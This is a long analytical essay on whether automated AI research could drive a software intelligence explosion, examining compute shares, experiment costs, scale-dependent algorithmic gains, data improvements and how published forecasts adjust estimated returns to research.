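The low training gains for multi-query attention and FlashAttention understate their value. Multi-query attention greatly reduces the resources needed to run a finished model, and FlashAttention speeds up training by using the chip's memory more efficiently.

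The largest gains all came from compute-dependent innovations. If the gains multiply, these innovations account for nearly 90 percent of the total on a log scale. But the experiments only weakly support the classification. The two compute-dependent innovations tested went from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew, and never became helpful. The benefits of layer normalization and rotary embeddings shrank, although under the classification they should have stayed about the same. The combined gain from all three compute-independent innovations fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. The two models also differ in size by a factor of only about two, which is not enough to show what happens in models thousands of times larger.

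The compute share depends on whether researchers needed a lot of compute to find these ideas or only to benefit from them. Josephson wrote that the largest advances required large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would support a high ε. In the more careful paper he co-wrote, Sanderson and colleagues state that they classify innovations by where each one yields gains, and that researchers may well discover compute-dependent innovations in small experiments.

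The history fits the paper better than Josephson's essay. A commenter on the essay pointed out that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of a current frontier training run. Barnett's figure for the transformer is similar. XLab's estimate that the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 comes from the original transformer paper. That paper's two main models each took less than 3 × 10^19 operations to train, so the gain was already visible at a small scale.

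These famous cases may understate how much compute research needs. A change that cuts compute use 20-fold is easy to notice in a small test, while one that saves 5 percent may require many long runs to distinguish from chance. Researchers also spent years refining these ideas into the versions used in current models, probably with much larger experiments. Josephson argues that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment can take dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers have. That would explain why access to compute still matters even if few discoveries require a full-size training run.

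Cases like these make the extreme values of ε hard to believe. If all the progress came from growing compute, it would be strange for such valuable ideas to come from such small experiments. But we can't tell from the histories how many more ideas the same people would have found with ten times the compute, so we can't use them to choose between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Laboratories with little compute

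Some laboratories have had to work with less compute than their competitors. DeepSeek, a Chinese company affected by US export controls, trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours. Sanderson and colleagues note that Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better than DeepSeek-V3. They take this as evidence that software can keep improving when compute is scarce.

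DeepSeek is weaker evidence about experiment compute. Chip-hours for the final run show how efficient its software was, but not how much compute went into developing it. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, the company developed five itself and borrowed the rest. If every laboratory had been as short of chips as DeepSeek, there might have been fewer ideas to borrow. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money. If so, DeepSeek would have bought more compute at the going price if it could. Compute's share of its budget would then be too low as an estimate of ε, and the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's regression would not hold.

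Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether most software progress comes from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same group of researchers wherever they work. Researchers who move between companies would be especially informative. If their output falls when they move to a company with fewer chips, compute probably deserves much of the credit. But people also change jobs for reasons connected with their work, so the cause would still be uncertain.

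### Experiments that vary the compute

A randomized experiment, as Cunningham and colleagues recommend, would remove that doubt. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to estimate σ.

Varying compute alone would give λ·ε, the same product that poll respondents try to guess. If teams with ten times the compute made progress 2.5 times as fast, the product would be 0.4. To get ε itself, the experimenter would also have to vary team size. Varying both together would give information about σ, because the value of extra compute would depend on how many people were there to use it. The table shows the effect of ten times the compute on a small team and on a team ten times larger, if ε is 0.5 for the small team and λ is 1.

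| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Speedup for the small team | Speedup for the large team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

Progress is hard to measure because a few discoveries account for so much of it. Otherwise, even a rough experiment might detect differences this large. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies frequently find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, occasionally find ones worth 2 times and rarely find ones worth 10 times. On a log scale, one 10-times discovery equals almost thirteen 1.2-times improvements. A single lucky team could therefore decide the result unless the experiment included many teams or ran for a long time, and either would be expensive.

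The teams would also have to keep their findings from each other, or those with little compute would copy those with a lot. They would need time to adapt, since a researcher used to plentiful chips may waste the first months after moving to a small budget. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether ideas work at the scale of the largest models takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Even a successful experiment could probably vary the ratio of labor to compute by at most a factor of about ten. A company with automated researchers might have hundreds of times more labor for each chip, and σ could be different at that ratio.

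## Whether experiments get cheaper or must grow

The correction for compute treats chips, or the money spent on them, as an input to research. But researchers use chips to run experiments, and the compute a useful experiment needs can change. People who expect software progress to accelerate on fixed hardware make two arguments from this. One is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. The other is that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which grew along with compute. If so, researchers never got to run more of these experiments, and growing compute contributed little to past progress.

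The same comparison tests both arguments. Once AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency brings more growth in research input than accompanied each doubling in the past, and slows down if it brings less.

### Cheaper experiments

Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms so efficient that a laptop can train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments of that size. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues more generally that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

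This has happened on a small scale in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. Someone testing an idea on that model can now do 33 runs in the time one used to take. Contributors told interviewers that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so being able to test more ideas is valuable.

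To include this in the calculation, replace experiment compute K with K · A:

E = (K · A)^ε · L^(1−ε)

With hardware fixed, AI labor and the number of experiments both rise in proportion to A, so the forecaster no longer has to multiply r by 1 − ε. Leaving out that factor seems to raise the result from 0.32 to 0.96, based on the numbers Ho and Whitfill give in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

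But this calculation makes experiments cheaper only in the future. If better software lowers their cost, it did so in the past too, and research input was growing faster than the figures for chips and staff suggest. Including that growth gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 · (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 · 0.85) = 0.58

The table shows where the growth in research input comes from, in log units per year. The last column assumes that software keeps improving at its past rate of 1.1.

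| Source of growth | In the past | With hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 0.87 | 0 |
| Cheaper experiments | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| More labor | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.89 | 1.10 |

Experiments that need less compute add 0.74 to both columns. Without this addition, the totals are 1.15 and 0.36, and dividing the second by the first gives the earlier 0.32. Adding the same amount to both totals moves their ratio closer to 1, but can't move it past 1. Greenblatt's growth rates and compute share of 0.4, for example, give 0.94 instead of 0.90. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year with the same compute share, the ratio would fall from 1.34 to 1.18.

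Counting experiments instead of chips doesn't change the forecast. In the Jones equation, the fall in compute needed per experiment multiplies the growth rate by A^(ελ), which partly offsets the factor A^(−β) for ideas getting harder to find. A forecaster who counts chips sees only the net effect in the historical data and infers a smaller β. If λ is 0.6, this forecaster infers a β of 0.63, and one who counts experiments infers 1.03. Both predict that each doubling of software efficiency will take 35 percent longer than the last. They would agree even if the compute needed per experiment fell only half as fast as software improved, as long as that fraction stayed the same.

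So the argument helps only if software progress reduces the compute needed for experiments more in the future than it did in the past. It might, if AI researchers worked specifically on reducing that compute, but human researchers had the same incentive.

This all assumes the Cobb-Douglas form. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, extra labor alone can speed up progress only to a limit, so experiments that need less compute matter much more. Davidson argues that such experiments undermine the objection that compute would hold back progress, because a laboratory can increase both inputs without buying chips. He is right that the limit would rise as software improved. Progress would still slow down if r were 0.58, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than both inputs.

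The ceiling could also rise too slowly. Experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers run on inference, and the two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually limits progress. A σ below 1 also looks more likely if software progress makes experiments cheaper. In that case, the effective price of research compute fell more than chip prices did, and allowing for this reduces Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89.

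### Experiments near the size of the largest models

A skeptic can answer that experiments on old models are of little use, even if they take less compute than ever, because they won't show whether a method will fail in a much larger model. Davidson frames this objection in terms of "near-frontier" experiments, such as those that use 1 percent of a laboratory's compute. If the laboratory's hardware is fixed, the number of experiments of that size is fixed too.

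Whitfill and Wu point out that better software doesn't increase the number either, because it makes research compute and training compute more effective in the same proportion.

Skeptics see this as a reason to expect a bottleneck, but it also changes how much credit compute deserves for past progress. If the largest training runs grew as fast as experiment compute, the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, and only labor made research input grow. Research input then grew at 0.33 · 0.85, or 0.28. With hardware fixed and AI systems doing the research, it would grow at 0.33 · 1.1, or 0.36. The ratio is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, which is the labor-only estimate. Greenblatt's numbers give a ratio of 2.67. The compute share cancels out, so the ratio is the same whether that share is 0.4 or 0.67.

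This result holds only if the largest training runs stop growing once hardware is fixed. A company could keep enlarging them for a while by taking chips away from experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which left enough for nine more runs of that size. If final runs used 50 percent, the remaining compute would be enough for only one more run of the new size. At a compute share of 0.67, the drop from nine to one would cut research input by more than three quarters.

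The result also depends on the assumption that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant in the past. Using Ho and Whitfill's figures, the estimate drops below 1 if that number grew by more than about 13 percent a year. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If OpenAI's costs followed the general hardware trend, its computing power grew about fivefold a year, so its number of near-frontier experiments grew by between about 0 and 24 percent a year. Those growth rates give estimates from 1.3 down to 0.86, so the available data don't show whether this argument puts the estimate above or below 1.

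In a more optimistic scenario, a company could stop making its models more capable for a time and work only on making them cheaper to train and run. Experiments near the size of its best model would then get cheaper too. If the number of such experiments was constant in the past, this gives an estimate of 3.9. The company would get a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers no smarter than before, which it could later use to develop a better model. This would work only if it could keep finding ways to make the same model cheaper.

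### If experiments and labor are poor substitutes

The 1.29 in the frontier-size argument depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes that σ is 1. When Whitfill and Wu use near-frontier experiments as the input, they estimate that σ is about zero. This is the best available evidence for that way of measuring experiments, and it suggests that the form is wrong. Their data are too weak to establish this, but a forecaster who thinks research depends on large experiments should take seriously the possibility that extra researchers can't replace them.

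The acceleration could end quickly even if labor is only a moderately poor substitute for compute. Suppose compute's share is 0.67 today and the returns to labor start at 1.29. If σ is 0.5, progress stops accelerating once labor has grown by about 44 percent, and even unlimited labor can raise research input to only 1.5 times its current level. If σ is 0.83, the acceleration lasts until labor has grown about sixfold. With Greenblatt's numbers, where compute's share is 0.4, it lasts until labor has grown about fivefold in the first case and several thousandfold in the second. These results depend heavily on compute's share, which dropped out of the first calculation.

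In the extreme case where σ is zero, the scarcer input alone determines research input. Suppose the scarcer input was near-frontier experiments, and their number stayed constant. Then research input didn't grow, yet software efficiency still tripled each year. In the Jones equation, that is possible only if β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. A fixed stock of chips would then keep producing software progress at the same rate. It's hard to believe that β is zero, so either σ is above zero or near-frontier experiments were not the main constraint.

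Davidson makes a related argument from history. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

This is good evidence against the extreme case, but weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because staff growth could have made up for some of the lost experiments. A single company could also have kept its number of experiments steady by increasing its research budget as fast as its training budget, even while the world total fell. Estimates of software progress are also too rough to rule out a modest slowdown.

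Davidson adds that inputs tend to be better substitutes over long periods than over short ones. This may be because people need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs, an idea from the economist Charles Jones. A laboratory that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might waste most of them at first. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize the work in days or weeks, but they might need experiments to learn which new methods work.

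Even under Cobb-Douglas, the frontier-size argument implies surprisingly high returns to research. Since the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow along with labor, r has to be about 3.9 to explain past progress. Doubling both inputs would then make software about 15 times as efficient.

### Learning from small experiments

AI researchers might be able to skip many near-frontier experiments if they get good enough at predicting the results from smaller ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

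In Whitfill and Wu's equation, x is the number of useful experiments that fit into the compute of one frontier training run. A constant x doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems are no better than people at predicting large-scale results from small runs. But if people need runs a thousandth of the frontier size and AI researchers could learn as much from runs a ten-thousandth of it, x would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. This is one way thinking could replace compute even if researchers still need experiments.

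But predicting GPT-4's performance was easier than predicting whether a new idea will work, because OpenAI was extending a trend across similarly built models. Someone testing a new idea has to know whether it will still beat the old method at a larger scale. Josephson's Epoch AI essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* claims that the largest advances couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions, though cases such as the transformer count against this. The speedrun is also limited evidence. METR (2026), the nonprofit that studied it, thinks AI agents might solve many "toy" training problems without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms.

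AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by fixing bugs before it starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear and analyzing the data more thoroughly. These gains are plausible because they mostly require careful work. But they are limited, since every experiment takes some time, and the skeptic in Davidson's essay expects progress to slow once laboratories have exhausted them.

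Another way around the shortage is to work on software that needs little compute to improve. Eth and Davidson mention fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model), better prompts, and scaffolding (surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task). They cite an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often raised performance in a particular domain as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times.

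Davidson argues that only one such route has to work. If pre-training research stalled for lack of compute, AI researchers could switch to scaffolding. At Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, a route would support acceleration if its compute share were below 0.16. That assumes software improved as fast along that route as overall, and that the gains continue when the underlying model stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful. Eth and Davidson also note that the training stages after pre-training are becoming longer and more important, so experiments on them may come to need more compute.

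### Comparing the three cases

The table compares the results of counting chips, counting experiments at a fixed level of capability, and counting near-frontier experiments. The 0.90 comes from the commenter who corrected Greenblatt. The other results are new calculations from published growth rates. They assume that σ is 1 and that the largest training runs stop growing when hardware does. The growth rates and the last column use Ho and Whitfill's numbers, and the last column also assumes that λ is 0.6.

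| Experiment input | Past growth of research input | Growth with hardware fixed | Result, Ho and Whitfill's numbers | Result, Greenblatt's numbers | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.15 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 35% longer than the last |
| Experiments at a fixed capability | 1.89 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 35% longer than the last |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 2.67 | 3% shorter than the last |

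The bottom row gives 3 percent, compared with 9 percent in the labor-only calculation for the same 1.29. Labor is only a third of research input here, so extra AI researchers speed up progress less.

A company could tell these cases apart by checking how much compute it used for the experiments that led it to adopt each software improvement. If compute per experiment fell as software improved, the same chips could run more experiments. If it stayed the same, chips are a fair measure of experiment input. If it grew as fast as the compute for the company's largest training runs, the frontier-size argument is right about the past.

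The public record suggests something in between. Barnett estimates that the compute behind compute-heavy pre-training innovations grew about 2.5 times a year, which is faster than the first two cases imply but slower than the growth of frontier training runs. If researchers needed their experiments to grow this fast, and that growth stopped when hardware stopped growing, Ho and Whitfill's numbers would give a result between 0.5 and 0.7.

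Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A company could take changes it has already tested at full size, including some that failed, and retest them at a range of smaller sizes. The smallest size that reliably separates the successes from the failures is the minimum for a useful experiment. Repeating this for several generations of models would show whether that minimum grows as frontier models get larger.

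## Software gains that appear only at larger scale

Researchers use growing compute to run experiments, but it also affects measured software progress. Some software improvements save more compute in a large training run than in a small one, so software can seem to improve every year just because developers train larger models.

Suppose a bakery buys a kneading machine that saves a little work on small batches of dough and a lot on large ones. If the bakery makes larger batches every year, the work per loaf keeps falling compared with kneading by hand, even though nobody has improved the machine.

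Suppose a training method does as well with 100 units of compute as the old method does with 400. With 1,000 units it matches 8,000 units of the old method, and with 10,000 units it matches 160,000. If a laboratory makes its training runs ten times larger each year, the method's efficiency advantage doubles each year. If its researchers also find improvements that raise efficiency by 50 percent each year in runs of any size, measured software efficiency triples each year. Only the 50 percent annual growth continues if training runs stop growing.

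In log growth rates, this is

g_A = g_fixed + s · g_C

where g_A is the measured growth of software efficiency, g_fixed is its growth at a constant training scale, and g_C is the growth rate of the compute in the training runs. The number s is the percentage by which the saving rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. In the example s is 0.30, and 1.10 = 0.41 + 0.30 · 2.30.

A forecast for fixed hardware needs g_fixed, so the formula for the returns to labor becomes

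returns to labor at fixed compute = (1−ε) · (g_A − s · g_C) / (ε · g_K + (1−ε) · g_L)

Counting experiment compute makes the denominator larger, and removing the effect of scale makes the numerator smaller. With the example's numbers and OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85, removing the effect of scale lowers the labor-only estimate from 1.29 to 0.48, even if experiments need no compute. However, a forecaster who takes ε from researchers' judgments could count some of the effect of scale twice, because people who imagine working with a tenth of the compute may also be imagining smaller final models.

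### Testing old and new models at several sizes

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace past gains in language models to particular inventions. It starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. No single component made a big difference. The modern placement of the normalization step cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, the modern optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67, and rotary position embeddings by 1.44. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates suggests that a modern transformer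 is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network many language models used before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for inventions the experiments didn't test, such as better datasets, the total gain at this scale was about 76-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's compute advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a loose error target to 29 at a stricter one. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the transformer's avoidable error by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent. As compute grew, error fell at almost the same rate for a modern transformer as for one without the main improvements made since 2017, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any of the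 sizes tested.

They also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, named after its first author, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times the data. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the developer would increase both about tenfold. The two rules work about equally well at moderate scale, but the Kaplan rule wastes more and more compute as training runs grow.

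Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 training runs gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

On a log scale, the total accounts for 81 percent of the 22,000-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Data, tokenizers (which split text into pieces for the model) and many small inventions could explain the rest.

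The weak point is extrapolating trends from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25 percent in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the results at the smallest scales unchanged. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. I trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale much more than the figure of 352.

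Some errors understate how much software gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. The gain from training models to reason by rewarding correct answers probably depends on scale too, because a model that almost never answers correctly gets too few rewards to learn from. But nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

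### How much growth remains at a fixed scale

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent of the progress. Fixed hardware would not have eliminated all of that, because the larger of the two, the transformer, also saves a lot of compute in small runs.

Forethought makes a more useful comparison, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing compute, but 155-fold in training runs held at 10^18 operations. On a log scale, the second gain is about half the first. Assuming the gains took place over 2017 to 2025, Forethought calculates doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The Epoch AI essay converts nearly the same total as the larger gain into a growth rate of only 2.23 times a year, which implies a period of about 12 years. The choice of period changes both rates but not the ratio between them.

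If half of Ho and Whitfill's 1.1 came from growing scale, the labor-only estimate would fall from 1.29 to 0.65. With a compute share of 0.40, the returns to labor at fixed compute would fall from 0.64 to 0.32.

But the proportion depends heavily on the scale at which compute is fixed. At 10^16 operations, the gain in the revised study is about 20 times, or 37 percent of the total on a log scale. If developers had already had 2025 hardware in 2017, switching from LSTMs to transformers would have given them the full advantage at once, and the gain at fixed scale would have been the same 21,400 times. A software intelligence explosion would start with very large training runs, so a new scale-dependent idea would help immediately. The explosion would miss only the extra savings that old ideas yield as training runs grow.

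The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies an s of about 0.35. The same series doesn't improve at all relative to other transformers of the same design. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rapid measured progress relative to an old method doesn't guarantee any progress beyond current models.

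### The image-recognition comparison

Image recognition offers another way to estimate the effect of scale. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in computer vision doubles every 9 months. Forethought attributes the difference to scale, because OpenAI tracked a fixed level of capability. To account for this, Forethought multiplies its own estimate of the returns by 9/16.

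Epoch AI's estimate also covers a period that ends in 2022, three years later than OpenAI's. If both estimates were right and differed only because of the period, efficiency would have doubled about every four and a half months from 2019 to 2022, more than three times the earlier pace. The difference in period could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The choice of target could also have made software progress look slow. AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, and easy targets tend to have this effect for reasons other than hardware. For example, an improvement that lets a model recognize images AlexNet always got wrong may barely reduce the compute needed to match AlexNet.

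Even if scale explained the entire gap, multiplying by 9/16 would be too large a reduction. As software improves, developers can match AlexNet with smaller training runs, in which scale-dependent ideas save less compute. Growth at a fixed scale is therefore faster than growth at a fixed capability, by a factor of 1 + s. No one seems to have measured s for image recognition, but if it were 0.35, as for transformers and LSTMs, a 16-month doubling at fixed capability would correspond to a 12-month doubling at fixed scale. The reduction would then be about a quarter, rather than nearly half.

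The comparison is weak evidence about the size of the correction, because two teams measuring different things over different years could easily have got 9 and 16 months even if no gains depended on scale.

### Who gets credit for an idea that needs scale

Those who give researchers most of the credit can reply that researchers still had to find the scale-dependent ideas. Training a larger LSTM doesn't turn it into a transformer. Without the transformer's invention, s would have been zero and the extra compute would have added nothing to software efficiency.

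That is true of the past, but the forecast is about which ideas researchers could still find if hardware stopped growing. Forethought wrote in its 2025 paper on the speed of an intelligence explosion that each increase in hardware may have let researchers look for methods at a scale nobody had searched before. They could find the easy improvements there and then move on to the next scale. On fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to keep searching a scale that others had already searched.

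Only some software gains have depended on larger scale. The transformer's advantage was visible in the small experiments that introduced it, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale used in 2017. The Chinchilla rule's advantage was small until training runs became large. Training models to reason might also have looked like a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

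Larger runs can also make a good idea easier to recognize. At small scale, a researcher could mistake a new method's advantage for noise or careful tuning. Forethought's *Notes* points out that if the transformer had not been discovered until 2026, even a bad implementation would obviously have beaten an LSTM, because it might still have been 100 times as efficient, rather than the 1,000 times of a good one. If hardware were fixed, new ideas would stop getting easier to recognize in this way, although some would still be easy to spot at the scale already reached.

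Forethought also describes a way scale-dependence could make an explosion *more* likely. If hardware grows enough to allow training runs of 10^32 operations before AI systems take over research, those systems might find many methods that nobody could have found at 10^27. The past rate of progress at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to future progress. This is possible, but the effect would be strongest at the beginning, while there are still unexplored ideas at the new scale. Those ideas would still get harder to find once the hardware stopped growing.

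### Better data

Better data, as well as scale, may explain gains that look too large for the known inventions. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Growth of 10 times a year would have raised software efficiency about a millionfold between them, but their algorithms don't look that different. The essay suggests that most of the improvement came from better data. It draws on Beren Millidge's argument, also presented in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain.

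Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text. They now filter it, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add text written by other models for the tasks they care about. Better data would also explain why models kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent inventions can't easily explain. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress, so the essay's author doubts that either explanation is enough.

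Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

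Those two gains multiply to 44 times, but making both changes together gave only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. The separate gains therefore overstate the combined effect, and they don't give exact shares of the credit. The experiment also covers only small models, which may benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones do. It leaves out synthetic data and any training after pre-training.

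Data complicates an account of progress with only two inputs. Data bought from outside experts appears in neither a company's headcount nor its experiment compute. Suppose data has a share of 0.2 in research input, compute 0.4 and labor 0.4, and that the amount of purchased data grows at a log rate of 1.5. (The data figures are invented.) With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates,

r = 1.1 / (0.4 · 1.3 + 0.2 · 1.5 + 0.4 · 0.85) = 0.95

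If compute and purchased data both stop growing, the returns to labor are 0.4 · 0.95, or 0.38, instead of the 0.64 from the two-input calculation with the same compute share. If AI systems can produce data as useful as purchased data, and the supply rises with the number of AI systems, the returns are 0.57. But generating data also takes chips, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Much therefore depends on whether AI systems can replace the people who now supply data. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. For coding and mathematics, AI systems can also produce tasks and check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. Forethought's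 *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

### What this does to estimates of an explosion

The Epoch AI essay puts software progress at 10 times a year, rather than the 3 times a year used in earlier estimates, which raises the estimated returns to research. But it also argues that these estimates are much too high, because they credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs.

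The essay describes the first change as several-fold, but in steady growth r is proportional to the log growth rate, so r rises only by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. If half of the growth came from scale, as in Forethought's comparison at 10^18 operations, the second change almost cancels the first. The labor-only estimate becomes 0.5 · 2.30 / 0.85, or 1.35, close to the original 1.29. The author thinks the evidence on balance makes an explosion less likely than he had believed, but doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at roughly 15 percent.

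Chan and colleagues cite the transformer's dependence on scale as one reason to expect lower returns if compute were fixed or growing slowly, but they don't estimate how much lower. They also list reasons the returns could be higher, including improvements made after pre-training, which most estimates leave out.

The figure of one-half comes from pre-training inventions, mainly the transformer, and may not apply to improvements in data or in later stages of training. If careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, as Patel and Han suspect, s is negative for that part of progress. Measured growth would then be slower than growth at a fixed scale, and correcting for scale would raise the estimated returns. If reasoning training works much better in large models, the correction would instead lower the estimated returns by more than half.

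## How published forecasts make the correction

Most published forecasts of a software intelligence explosion start from a ratio whose denominator counts only researchers, then lower it by judgment to allow for fixed hardware. The size of that reduction often decides whether the final ratio is above or below 1, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the growth rates.

### A range cut in half

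In March 2025, Eth and Davidson measured research input by the number of human researchers and gave most weight to Epoch AI's estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision. They then allowed for progress that this estimate misses. Techniques such as scaffolding and faster inference multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Applying both factors in full would give 5.6, but their best guess was about 1 to 4.

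To allow for fixed hardware, they cut this estimate to about 0.5 to 2. They didn't calculate the halving, which has to account for two losses: experiment compute stops growing, and researchers can no longer look for ideas at ever larger scales. Their estimate would be lower if progress needs large experiments, and higher if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains.

Dividing by 2 correctly adjusts for experiment compute alone if compute gets half the credit for progress and grew as fast as the number of researchers. At OpenAI's growth rates, it is correct if compute's share of the credit is 0.40. At the same rates, Ho and Whitfill's share of 0.67 would make the divisor about 4 and the range 0.25 to 1, so none of it would be above the threshold.

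Eth and Davidson call an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely" if people don't act to prevent it, but they give no probability. To see how much the halving matters, suppose that r has a log-uniform distribution, which means it is equally likely to fall between any value in the range and its double (between 1 and 2, for example, or between 2 and 4). Acceleration is then certain under the original range and has a 50% chance under the halved range.

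### The steps from 1.4 to 1.2

In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden split the adjustment into separate steps in their Forethought paper on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be. They started from the same value of 1.4.

| Adjustment | Reason | Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision, with researchers as the only input | | 1.4 |
| Capabilities | More efficient training also produces smarter models | 2 | 2.8 |
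| Post-training | The data leave out fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting | 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute | It stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Hardware scale | Researchers can't search for ideas at new scales | 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Harder ideas by 2030 | Software moves closer to its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from the image-recognition comparison. The last step relies on a guess that software could become about ten billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, or ten tenfold improvements. Forethought assumes that r falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement and reaches zero at the limit. Three such improvements by 2030 would then lower r by three tenths of 1.7, or about 0.5.

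The upward adjustments multiply the estimate by 2.9 and the downward ones divide it by 3.4, so the final figure is close to the starting one. The final figure is only 20 percent above the threshold, and any one of the five factors could easily be off by that much. Forethought therefore assumes the true value could be up to three times higher or lower, which gives a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6.

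### What a smarter model is worth

The largest adjustment converts efficiency into capability. A company that learns to train models with half the compute can use the freed compute to get a better model, and a forecaster has to decide how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as the better one.

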